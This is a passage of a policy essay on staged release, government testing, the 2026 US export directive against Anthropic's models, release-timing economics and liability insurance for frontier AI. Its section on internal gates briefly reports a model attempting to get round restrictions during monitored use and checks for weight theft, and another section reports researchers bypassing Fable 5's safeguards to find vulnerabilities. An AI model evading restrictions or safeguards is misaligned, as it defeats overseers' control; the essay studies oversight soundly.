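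By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, choosing those whose software would be catastrophic to lose. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough for general release.

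Later that month Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5, a version for general sale with safeguards that block or limit risky work, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The US government then temporarily suspended access to both. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same division in November, when the Fable and Mythos versions shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. A stage of release has therefore become a lasting difference in what customers may do. The public gets most of the model's abilities soon but may never get the rest.

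OpenAI moved GPT-6 Astra through its release stages much faster. It announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework, and began the release two days later. A limited group of organisations got access first, followed by paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users*). OpenAI had promised those users access within days, which left little time to learn from the first group.

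OpenAI held back the most dangerous abilities for longer. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. A programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Separate filters and monitors were meant to catch the forbidden requests that the model did not refuse.

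These releases show that developers will restrict a model when the danger is easy to demonstrate. They are weaker evidence of whether a developer would hold back while a rival went ahead. Two days after Anthropic announced its plan for Mythos Preview, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing its own limited cybersecurity release. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic's caution or trying not to lose customers to Anthropic.

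### Anthropic's proposal for a law

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed binding rules. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that developers should have to submit their models to technical tests and audits, as aircraft makers do, and that government should be able to block or reverse a release that threatens public safety. He had previously supported laws that only required companies to disclose their practices, but he now thought the risks were clear enough to justify going further.

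The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) would cover developers whose models need more than 10^25 calculations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. At least one independent evaluator would also examine the models and publish its own view of the risks.

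Anthropic is less definite about the power to block a release and sets out options. In one, an agency could act if the developer had not completed the required reports, or if the evaluator was biased, unqualified, or given too little time or access. The agency could also act if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. It could seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

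Several of the options are meant to prevent favouritism. The agency could act only on the listed grounds, not on its own opinion of the risk, and would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. It might also have to go to court for each remedy, and developers could ask for fast judicial review. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random. These protections cover only developers, so they would not stop a developer from favouring some customers over others in the vetted stage.

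Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would review a risk report that the developer publishes at least every six months. Anthropic does not propose a fixed waiting period or say that the evaluator must finish before each model goes on sale. A developer could therefore release a new model between reviews, and the agency would have to review it afterward. Amodei's comparison with aircraft implies a stricter order, in which testing comes before release.

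Even a mandatory test before release may not stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, to run mandatory tests before release. CAISI could not have blocked a release, and developers could have released their models if it missed a deadline. Whether tests were finished before release would then depend on CAISI's staffing. If five developers each submitted a major model every two months and each test took 30 days, CAISI would be testing two or three models at any time. Removing the deadline would stop developers from releasing models before tests were finished, but it would also let an understaffed agency delay a model indefinitely.

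### Lessons from aircraft and medicines

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it, which usually takes five to nine years. Even the Boeing 737 MAX, a revision of an older design, took about five years. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the checking. After two crashes killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. So a regulator can reverse an approval, but a long certification process doesn't guarantee a good test if the manufacturer does much of the checking.

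Drug trials are more like staged release. Researchers typically give a new drug to fewer than 100 volunteers, then to up to several hundred patients, and then to several hundred or a few thousand. At each step they look for harms that were too rare to appear in the smaller group. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European system, and he wants to shorten that time.

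AI developers replace their models much too quickly for either timetable. Anthropic reached its fourth version of Mythos less than eight months after the first, and Gan's full-speed takeoff period lasts only 18 months. A seven-year review would in effect ban a model, because its developer would replace it long before the review ended. A review of a few weeks would have to rely on evidence that developers can produce in that time, and would miss harms that emerge only after long or widespread use.

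### Release as a contest to be first

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, uses a model of two competing firms to compare a delay with a minimum standard. Each firm chooses when to release its AI. Quality, q, rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and a better model does less harm. The firm that releases first gets a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the other gets the rest. A firm's payoff is

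e^(−rt) × q(t) × its market share

where t is the release date and r is the rate at which it discounts later income. In Qi's example, r is 0.1, α is 0.7, quality is 1 − e^(−t), and harm is (1 − q)². The unit of time is not specified, but if it is a year, r means that income loses about 10% of its value for each year of waiting.

A firm with no rival would wait 876 days to release its model, until further improvement was no longer worth the delay. A firm whose rival has already released would wait just as long, because it can no longer be first, and would then take 30% of the market. A firm is therefore willing to release first once 70% of the market with an early model is worth as much as 30% with a mature one, which happens after only 140 days, when quality is 32%. By Qi's measure, society would do best if both firms waited 963 days and released at a quality of 93%.

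Suppose a law makes every developer submit its finished model and then wait 90 days, without changing it, before selling it. Qi argues that this backfires because firms race to submit instead of to release. They submit on day 50, 90 days earlier than they would have released, so the model still goes on sale on day 140, but with a quality of only 13%.

Qi's payoff formula does not produce this result, because the delay postpones a firm's income by 90 days whether it goes first or second. Both payoffs fall by the same 2.4%, so leading and following compare as before. The firm still submits on day 140, and the same model goes on sale on day 230. The table compares the two versions with minimum standards and shows harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

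| Rule | Date submitted | Date on sale | Quality | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | Day 140 | 32% | 0.46 |
| 90-day delay, as Qi describes it | Day 50 | Day 140 | 13% | 0.76 |
| 90-day delay, from Qi's payoff formula | Day 140 | Day 230 | 32% | 0.46 |
| Minimum quality of 47% | Day 230 | Day 230 | 47% | 0.28 |
| Minimum quality of 93% | Day 963 | Day 963 | 93% | 0.01 |

Qi's warning can still apply if a firm has to meet a fixed date. If a rival not bound by the law plans to release on day 140, a firm under the 90-day rule has to submit by day 50 to match it. The delay could then lead to a worse model, so the rule is safer when it binds every competitor. Qi mentions China's system of security assessments before release as a possible example, but leaves open whether it has lowered quality.

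The assumption that development stops at submission also matters. Qi says that if firms could keep improving the model during the wait, they would release it on day 230 at a quality of 47%. But by the same payoff formula, a firm could submit an unfinished model on day 50, work on it during the 90-day wait and release it on day 140 at a quality of 32%, as it would have without the law. The wait therefore has no effect unless the law also restricts changes to the model after submission.

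The freeze could apply only to the model, leaving the developer free to strengthen the filters, monitors and access rules around it. Testers would have to check the new safeguards, but the version on trial would not become more capable. This kind of delay could make a release safer even if the developer would have finished the model on the same day without the law.

A minimum standard avoids the problem of early submission because the model has to be good enough on the day it goes on sale. In the example, a standard of 47% delays release by the same 90 days as the waiting period but removes more than a third of the harm. Qi finds that a standard set at the right level would produce the best outcome for society, but a regulator would first have to know that level and be able to measure it. Qi points out that the European Union has had trouble writing technical standards for its AI Act, and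 that a vague standard may amount to a delay.

A tax equal to the harm helps less. In Qi's example, it moves release from day 140 to about day 285. That recovers 54% of the welfare lost by rushing, but it closes less than a fifth of the gap in time, because the firm that releases first still gets 70% of the market. Qi would combine the tax with a standard.

The biggest weakness of Qi's model is its assumption that better AI systems are safer. With Mythos Preview, the improvement in capability created the danger. A standard for frontier models would have to measure safety separately from capability. A developer might then meet it sooner by hiring more safety staff, in which case the standard would increase safety effort without slowing development. Qi also describes the paper as preliminary and incomplete.

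In an extension, Qi lets firms release a model to a small group of users first. This narrow release is most useful when the firm is very uncertain about the harm the model could cause, because the firm can learn from a few users before exposing everyone. But the more a firm gains by being first, the sooner it opens the model to everyone. Astra went to selected organisations for a few days first, which fits this prediction. A law could set a minimum length for the narrow stage so that no developer lost customers by keeping to it.

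### Does a release gate reduce the reward for haste?

Delaying everyone's sales by the same amount does not reduce the leader's head start. Suppose developer A finishes a model on 1 March and B finishes a similar one on 1 June. If both must wait 90 days, A starts selling on 30 May and B on 30 August, so A still has three months alone in the market. At Gan's discount rate of 0.25% a month, the wait lowers A's payoff for rushing alone from 12 to about 11.9. That payoff would have to fall below 10 to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

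Mandatory staged release can erase a leading developer's head start only if it delays the leader longer than its followers. This might happen naturally if regulators needed five months to study the first model with a new and dangerous ability but only two months for the next, knowing what to look for. A three-month lead would then disappear. Regulators could also allow new models on sale only on set dates, perhaps once a quarter, so that finishing a few weeks early brought no commercial advantage.

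Even if mandatory staged release removed the entire sales advantage of finishing first, companies would still have an incentive to develop the technology first. In Gan's model of the race, the prize depends on when a developer reaches AI that surpasses human scientists, not on when it sells that AI. A company that could use such a system for its own research might gain far more from having it than from selling it a few months early. Unlike an unreleased drug, an unreleased model can help engineers build its successor. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced its limited release.

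A gate might even speed up research, because a developer that cannot sell a new model needs fewer chips to serve it. In Gan's baseline, moving a third of the compute that serves customers to capability research would make that research about 14% faster. By the arrival formula, this would shorten the takeoff period from 18 months to 16.6. Customers of older models would probably use some of those chips, so the real effect should be smaller.

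Lost revenue, however, can slow development, because a developer that earns less can buy fewer chips. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A long wait might therefore slow a company that relies on sales to pay for its next training run, but it would do little to slow one with rich investors or a profitable business elsewhere. On balance, a staged-release rule that covers only sales is a weak way to slow development, though it may be a good way to protect the public from a particular model.

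### Gates before internal use

Anthropic would require a developer's risk reports to cover internal models only if they are substantially riskier than the models the developer sells. With reports due every six months, a developer could use a model internally for weeks or months before having to describe its risk. A staged-release rule that covered internal use would require the developer to provide evidence about the risk before using the model.

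Anthropic staged the release of Mythos Preview within the company. For the first 24 hours, it let only a small group test the model and kept it out of the internal tools that AI agents use to work on the company's code. Staff ran about a dozen kinds of assessment, including a replay of a week's real coding requests, and checked whether the model would try to steal its own weights (the learned numbers needed to run it). They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, so research leaders allowed wider use.

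The test missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic discovered only during monitored internal use. Such behaviour can be very rare. Anthropic later recorded attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. Testers would need at least 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing something that rare. They would also need a wide range of realistic tasks, which are hard to provide while only a few people are allowed to use the model.

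So a single gate before internal use would either be too weak to find rare problems or would prevent the use that reveals them. Internal use could instead happen in stages. A small group would use the model in a sealed environment, then more staff would use it under close monitoring, and only later could it help with research on its successor, which is the stage that matters most for the race.

A short wait before that step does not slow research much, because staff can still use the previous model. If a new model would make research 20% faster, researchers would lose 2.8 days of work, measured at the old model's pace, during a 14-day wait like the one Anthropic adopted in November. If the new model would double their speed, they would lose 14 days. The nine-month rule that AI Futures Project proposes would have a much larger effect.

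OpenAI's restrictions on Astra slowed development more directly because they covered training. In August, before the Critical rating was certain, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It restarted its largest training run only once the new protections were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. OpenAI says its framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. A law could extend that requirement to other developers.

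The delay would depend on how soon a developer met the requirements. OpenAI met them in weeks, so even with this gate, the company's added caution lasted longer than the delay. Compliance would also be harder to check than with a gate on sales, because anyone can see whether a model is on the market, but only people with access to the company can see whether it is already using the model in research.

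### The costs of waiting

A developer that withholds a model also withholds its benefits. When Anthropic expanded access to Mythos Preview, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its programme had about 200 members at the time. Many of those outside it would benefit from repairs to shared software, but they could not use the model to scan their own code.

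The head start is also temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without adequate safeguards. If vetted access lasted longer than that, attackers could be using similar models while most defenders were still waiting for access. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use models with published weights and the safeguards removed.

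Early access is valuable. A bank in Anthropic's programme could repair its systems months before a competing bank outside it. The design company Canva had access to Astra before launch, and Mitchell quotes its praise for the model. A developer could use early access to reward loyal customers, and a government that approved the list could use it to reward political allies. Published criteria for choosing who gets access would limit this favouritism. Anthropic's test of how many people an attack could affect is a reasonable starting point for cybersecurity, although it favours very large organisations.

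Staged release also works only while the developer controls the model. A company can close a customer's account or switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps, and at each step it could not take back what it had published. A law should therefore treat publishing the weights as a separate, final gate that requires stronger evidence than general sale. Someone who stole the weights could bypass every gate, so the developer would have to secure them before internal use begins.

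## What happened when the US government tested and halted frontier models in 2026?

No federal law required staged release in 2026, but the US government intervened in two frontier releases that June. It asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, and it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Until then, the government's role had been to run voluntary tests.

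| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May | CAISI announces new testing agreements |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a small group |
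| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 4 August | Leading developers agree to a voluntary review framework |

### Tests that a developer can refuse

Under agreements of 5 May, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release and keep studying them afterwards. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month if the count starts with the 2024 agreements. Developers often reduce or remove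 a model's safeguards before handing it over so that testers can see everything it can do.

According to the announcement, the agreements are for sharing information, encouraging voluntary improvements and helping the government understand what AI can do. It doesn't mention any duty for developers to submit a model or any government power to delay a release. Under those terms, a developer could release a model while CAISI was still testing it, or release it unchanged after a bad result. But the agreements give the government early knowledge of a model, which it can use to make a request or to act under another law.

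CAISI also had a new director, Chris Fall. Axios reports that he took over after the administration reportedly pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who had been in the job for four days.

### What Executive Order 14409 added

The order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave other agencies a larger role. National security agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

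All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance before release. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still be within the order's terms. The order also sets no minimum length for the trusted-partner stage.

The administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), which quotes Trump's worry about getting in the way of the American lead over China. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

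The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers could decline to take part, that the criteria could turn out too narrow, and that the review could be too short to find the danger. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets. The order's focus on hacking also matters for the race, because a model that was very good at automating AI research but unremarkable at breaking into computers could fall outside the review, even though it might speed up development more than any other model.

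The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to it at a meeting three days later. In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way and pointed out that companies left out of the briefing would find it hard to decide whether to join.

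Secrecy also limits how much the framework can reduce competitive pressure. Even a company that has seen the terms doesn't know whether a rival gave the government 30 days or two days with a new model, unless the government tells it. The framework might therefore make individual releases safer without giving any developer a reason to slow down.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. It barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real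 time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains. The 2026 letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

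The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a Commerce regulation that allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

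Neither ground clearly covers what Commerce did. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the customer receives an answer, not the model's weights. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce the power over remote access that it assumed in the letter it already had.

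The government could reply that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, since a foreign company could put a huge number of questions to an American model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States still treat the two differently. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive overturned. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little time to test the question in court.

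### Two accounts of the danger

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. The company had argued on 12 June that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

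Government officials gave less detail. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's position that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He also told the committee that other departments did not need to review the letter first.

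Kessler named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce had restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers thought highly of. But Anthropic is the only source for that opinion and reported it after more than two weeks of negotiation, so its report is not evidence of what CAISI advised on 12 June.

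In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked for the missing evidence. They wanted to know whether other available models had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested those models by the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. Without those answers, an outsider cannot tell whether Commerce stopped a serious danger or overreacted to a minor one.

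The episode also shows a limit of testing before release. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had warned that narrower bypasses were likely, and Amazon found one within days of the launch. Regulators therefore need a way to act after release. In this case, the halt took effect within hours because the models ran on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled.

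### What changed before the controls ended

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The classifier increased safety effort, but only slightly if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything the technique made possible.

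Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own technical staff helping the testers. It promised to report serious bypasses quickly and set aside compute for government research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The scale would measure how much ability a bypass adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to use and to find. An agreed scale would let a regulator say in advance what would trigger a recall.

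The Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the controls in two steps. His letter of 26 June allowed approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, and reserved his right to change the list of organisations at any time. His letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement for both models. His public explanation gives other developers no test to prepare for. He said the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

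### Did government review delay a launch?

GPT-5.6 is the clearest example. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), dated 26 June, that it had shown the government its models and plans before the launch, and that the government had asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government approved each of the roughly 20 partners, but OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. The public got the models on 9 July, according to Coleman (2026) in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, 13 days after the preview began.

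The government may not be responsible for all 13 days. One reason OpenAI gave for releasing in phases was its own uncertainty about how people might use the model's stronger hacking abilities, and it kept testing the safeguards during the preview. Neither NIST's announcement nor the companies' statements mention any launch delayed by CAISI's 40 earlier evaluations.

OpenAI complied with a request it was legally free to refuse. It called the limited start the "strongest path to broader availability" and objected to making such a process permanent. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced a rival's best models off the market. Fear of similar treatment probably influenced OpenAI, although the company did not mention this in its statement. Kessler made the threat explicit in July, when he told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow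 the route in the executive order.

The order does not rule out that threat. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out, the promise not to require licences does not mention export controls. A developer can therefore refuse to take part in the reviews, but refusing might make another letter more likely.

### What the interventions did to the incentive to rush

A suspension makes being first less valuable, but eighteen days is only about a fifth of a three-month lead. If the whole extra gain from rushing alone came from sales during that lead, losing a fifth of them would lower the payoff from 12 to 11.6, still well above the 10 from waiting. A developer that expected a much longer suspension would have more reason to wait.

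Whether a penalty encourages restraint also depends on how much waiting lowers a developer's risk of receiving it. A fine deters haste because a developer can avoid it by waiting. Suppose a suspension lowers a developer's payoff by 10, and the chance of suspension is 40% for a developer that rushes and 30% for one that waits. Waiting then reduces the expected loss by only 1, and rushing remains dominant in the prisoner's dilemma until that reduction exceeds 2. If Anthropic is right that rival models could do the same things, a careful developer had little protection from suspension. Developers at least learned to answer government warnings promptly, which takes little time, if the administration is right that Anthropic ignored one.

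None of the accounts from Anthropic, Commerce or Congress measures whether rivals gained customers during the suspension. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find software that relied on the two models and consider rerouting it. Some of that work could have gone to competitors, but Anthropic's older models also remained available. OpenAI could not use its newest model to take advantage of the suspension, because GPT-5.6 did not reach the general public until eight days after Fable 5 returned. In the last days of June, the government had kept both companies' best new models from most customers without any common rule.

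Unlike a restriction on sales, the directive also applied within Anthropic. The company's foreign employees lost access to the new models for two weeks, when Claude was writing most of the company's code. This could have slowed research, but those employees still had Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's accounts include no estimate of the lost time. The request to OpenAI covered only outside customers, so OpenAI could keep using GPT-5.6 in its own research.

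Some later plans did change. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access, and both companies accepted the framework in August. There is less evidence that public releases slowed. OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Astra from selected organisations to paying users within days of its September release, although the government may already have had the model for some time. Anthropic's November pause on general releases went much further than the August agreement, but Amodei presented it as the company's own decision.

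### OpenAI's plan for mandatory tests

A law could replace private letters with published rules. In June, OpenAI outlined one, the proposal mentioned earlier under which CAISI would have to test the most capable models but could not block them. Khan (2026) examines it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. CAISI would recommend ways to reduce the risk, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. OpenAI does not want a single institution to act as gatekeeper. Khan accepts that this has value, but objects that a catastrophe could still happen after a published warning, and that paying damages would not undo it.

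She also criticises OpenAI's rule that developers may release a model if CAISI misses its deadline. CAISI has completed about two evaluations a month in the past. If five developers each submitted a model every two months, it would fall behind by one model every two months, and one model in five would be released without a finished test. If every developer had to wait for its result, six models would be in the queue after a year, and a new one would wait three months before its test began. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late, or enough funding to match its workload. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. She expects the main constraints to be scarce experts and secure facilities, since the computing needed for tests is comparatively cheap.

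OpenAI's plan would also override state laws on the same risks, including California's SB 53. Khan warns that Congress could do this quickly, whereas there are no agreed methods yet for measuring loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself. The state rules might then disappear years before the federal tests worked. The plan would override them only with the federal framework "in place", so Congress would have to decide whether that meant an enacted law or working tests.

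The plan might not prevent another episode like the one in June. Unless Congress also limited Commerce's export powers, a developer could pass CAISI's test and still receive a letter three days after launch. Anthropic's proposal would address this more directly by letting an agency block a release on listed grounds and giving developers a quick route to court.

### Strengthening the existing order

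The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy organisation, wants to keep the voluntary system but make its decisions easier to check. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director helps to set the standard for a covered model and also decides which models meet it. The federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) warns that nobody outside the small group of agencies involved would catch a mistake.

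The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and government contracts, and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation considers the added time and cost manageable.

It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. The order contains none, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June showed that he could add or remove organisations whenever he chose. Published criteria would limit favouritism and let a hospital or power company find out whether it qualified. They would not slow development, because developers could still decide whether to submit a model and when to release it.

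## Could insurance make rushing too expensive?

A suspension like the one in June discourages developers from rushing only if they can expect to avoid it by being careful. Liability insurance should meet that condition better, because an insurer loses money if it charges careless developers too little. The law first makes a developer liable for harm its models do to others, and an insurer then takes on that risk for a premium. To keep its payouts down, the insurer can charge dangerous developers more, refuse those that don't meet its conditions, and send inspectors. The developer therefore pays for its risk every year, before any accident happens.

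Insurance can also create moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will pay for the harm. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, though he says it did not fund the research.

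### What a premium can deter

Suppose rushing adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm rises by $10 billion. Rushing also gives the developer a lead worth $5 billion. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would wait. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can lose only that much, so rushing raises its own expected loss by $1 billion and leaves it with an expected net gain of $4 billion. A developer that cannot pay for all the harm it could cause is called judgment-proof, and liability gives it no reason to avoid the harm beyond its assets.

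Suppose the law requires insurance, and the insurer can see whether the developer is rushing and charges a fair premium, equal to the expected payout. Insurance then adds to the deterrent only for the part of a loss that the developer could not have paid itself. For a loss it could have paid, rushing costs the same on average with or without insurance. One extra percentage point of risk of a $50 billion loss costs the developer an average of $500 million, as damages or as premium. The table applies this to the $1 trillion accident.

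| What is available to pay for the harm | Added expected cost of rushing | Net gain from rushing |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, up to $1 trillion | $10bn | −$5bn |
| The developer's $100bn in assets | $1bn | $4bn |
| Those assets plus $20bn of cover | $1.2bn | $3.8bn |
| Those assets plus $450bn of cover | $5.5bn | −$0.5bn |
| $200bn of cover, with liability capped there | $2bn | $3bn |
| $20bn of cover, with liability capped there | $0.2bn | $4.8bn |

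This developer would wait only if it had to carry more than $400 billion of cover, but Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion. All US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which also has to cover every other risk they insure. If the law limits liability to the amount insured, insurance strengthens the deterrent only when that amount exceeds the developer's own assets. A $20 billion cap would weaken the deterrent, reducing this developer's cost of rushing from $1 billion to $200 million, as the last row shows.

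Insurance works better for smaller companies and smaller disasters. Take a start-up with $2 billion in assets that could cause a $20 billion accident. If rushing adds one percentage point to the risk, it costs the start-up $20 million in expected losses without insurance, or $200 million in higher premiums with full cover. A lead worth $100 million would therefore tempt it to rush only if it were uninsured. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that companies take more risks when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Trout also cites a study of drilling companies in which compulsory insurance reduced the problem.

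At the other extreme, nobody could collect full damages for the largest losses. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that nobody could sue after human extinction or a disaster that left no working courts. Damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. At an illustrative $10 million per death, they would total $10 trillion, 500 times the most cover Trout thinks a company can buy.

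A company may still fear bankruptcy more than the table implies, because it would lose its future profits as well as its current assets. Trout discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this fear can make a firm more careful than the law intends if an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy. If the firm is more likely to fail for ordinary business reasons, it takes even less care than its limited assets would suggest. Trout thinks this describes many AI start-ups, because they have more reason to worry about falling behind a rival than about a rare disaster.

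The type of liability also affects how fast developers move. Under a negligence rule, victims have to prove that the developer was careless, and in practice courts compare its conduct with the best practice in its industry. This mainly gives a developer a reason to match its rivals' precautions, and if every developer rushes, a court may treat rushing as normal. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so any activity that adds risk raises the damages it can expect to pay, which can slow it down.

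### The nuclear precedent

At first, American insurers offered no cover for nuclear power plants. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited an operator's liability to the most insurance the nuclear industry could buy. The government also agreed to indemnify operators, but later gradually replaced this indemnity with cover that operators provide for one another.

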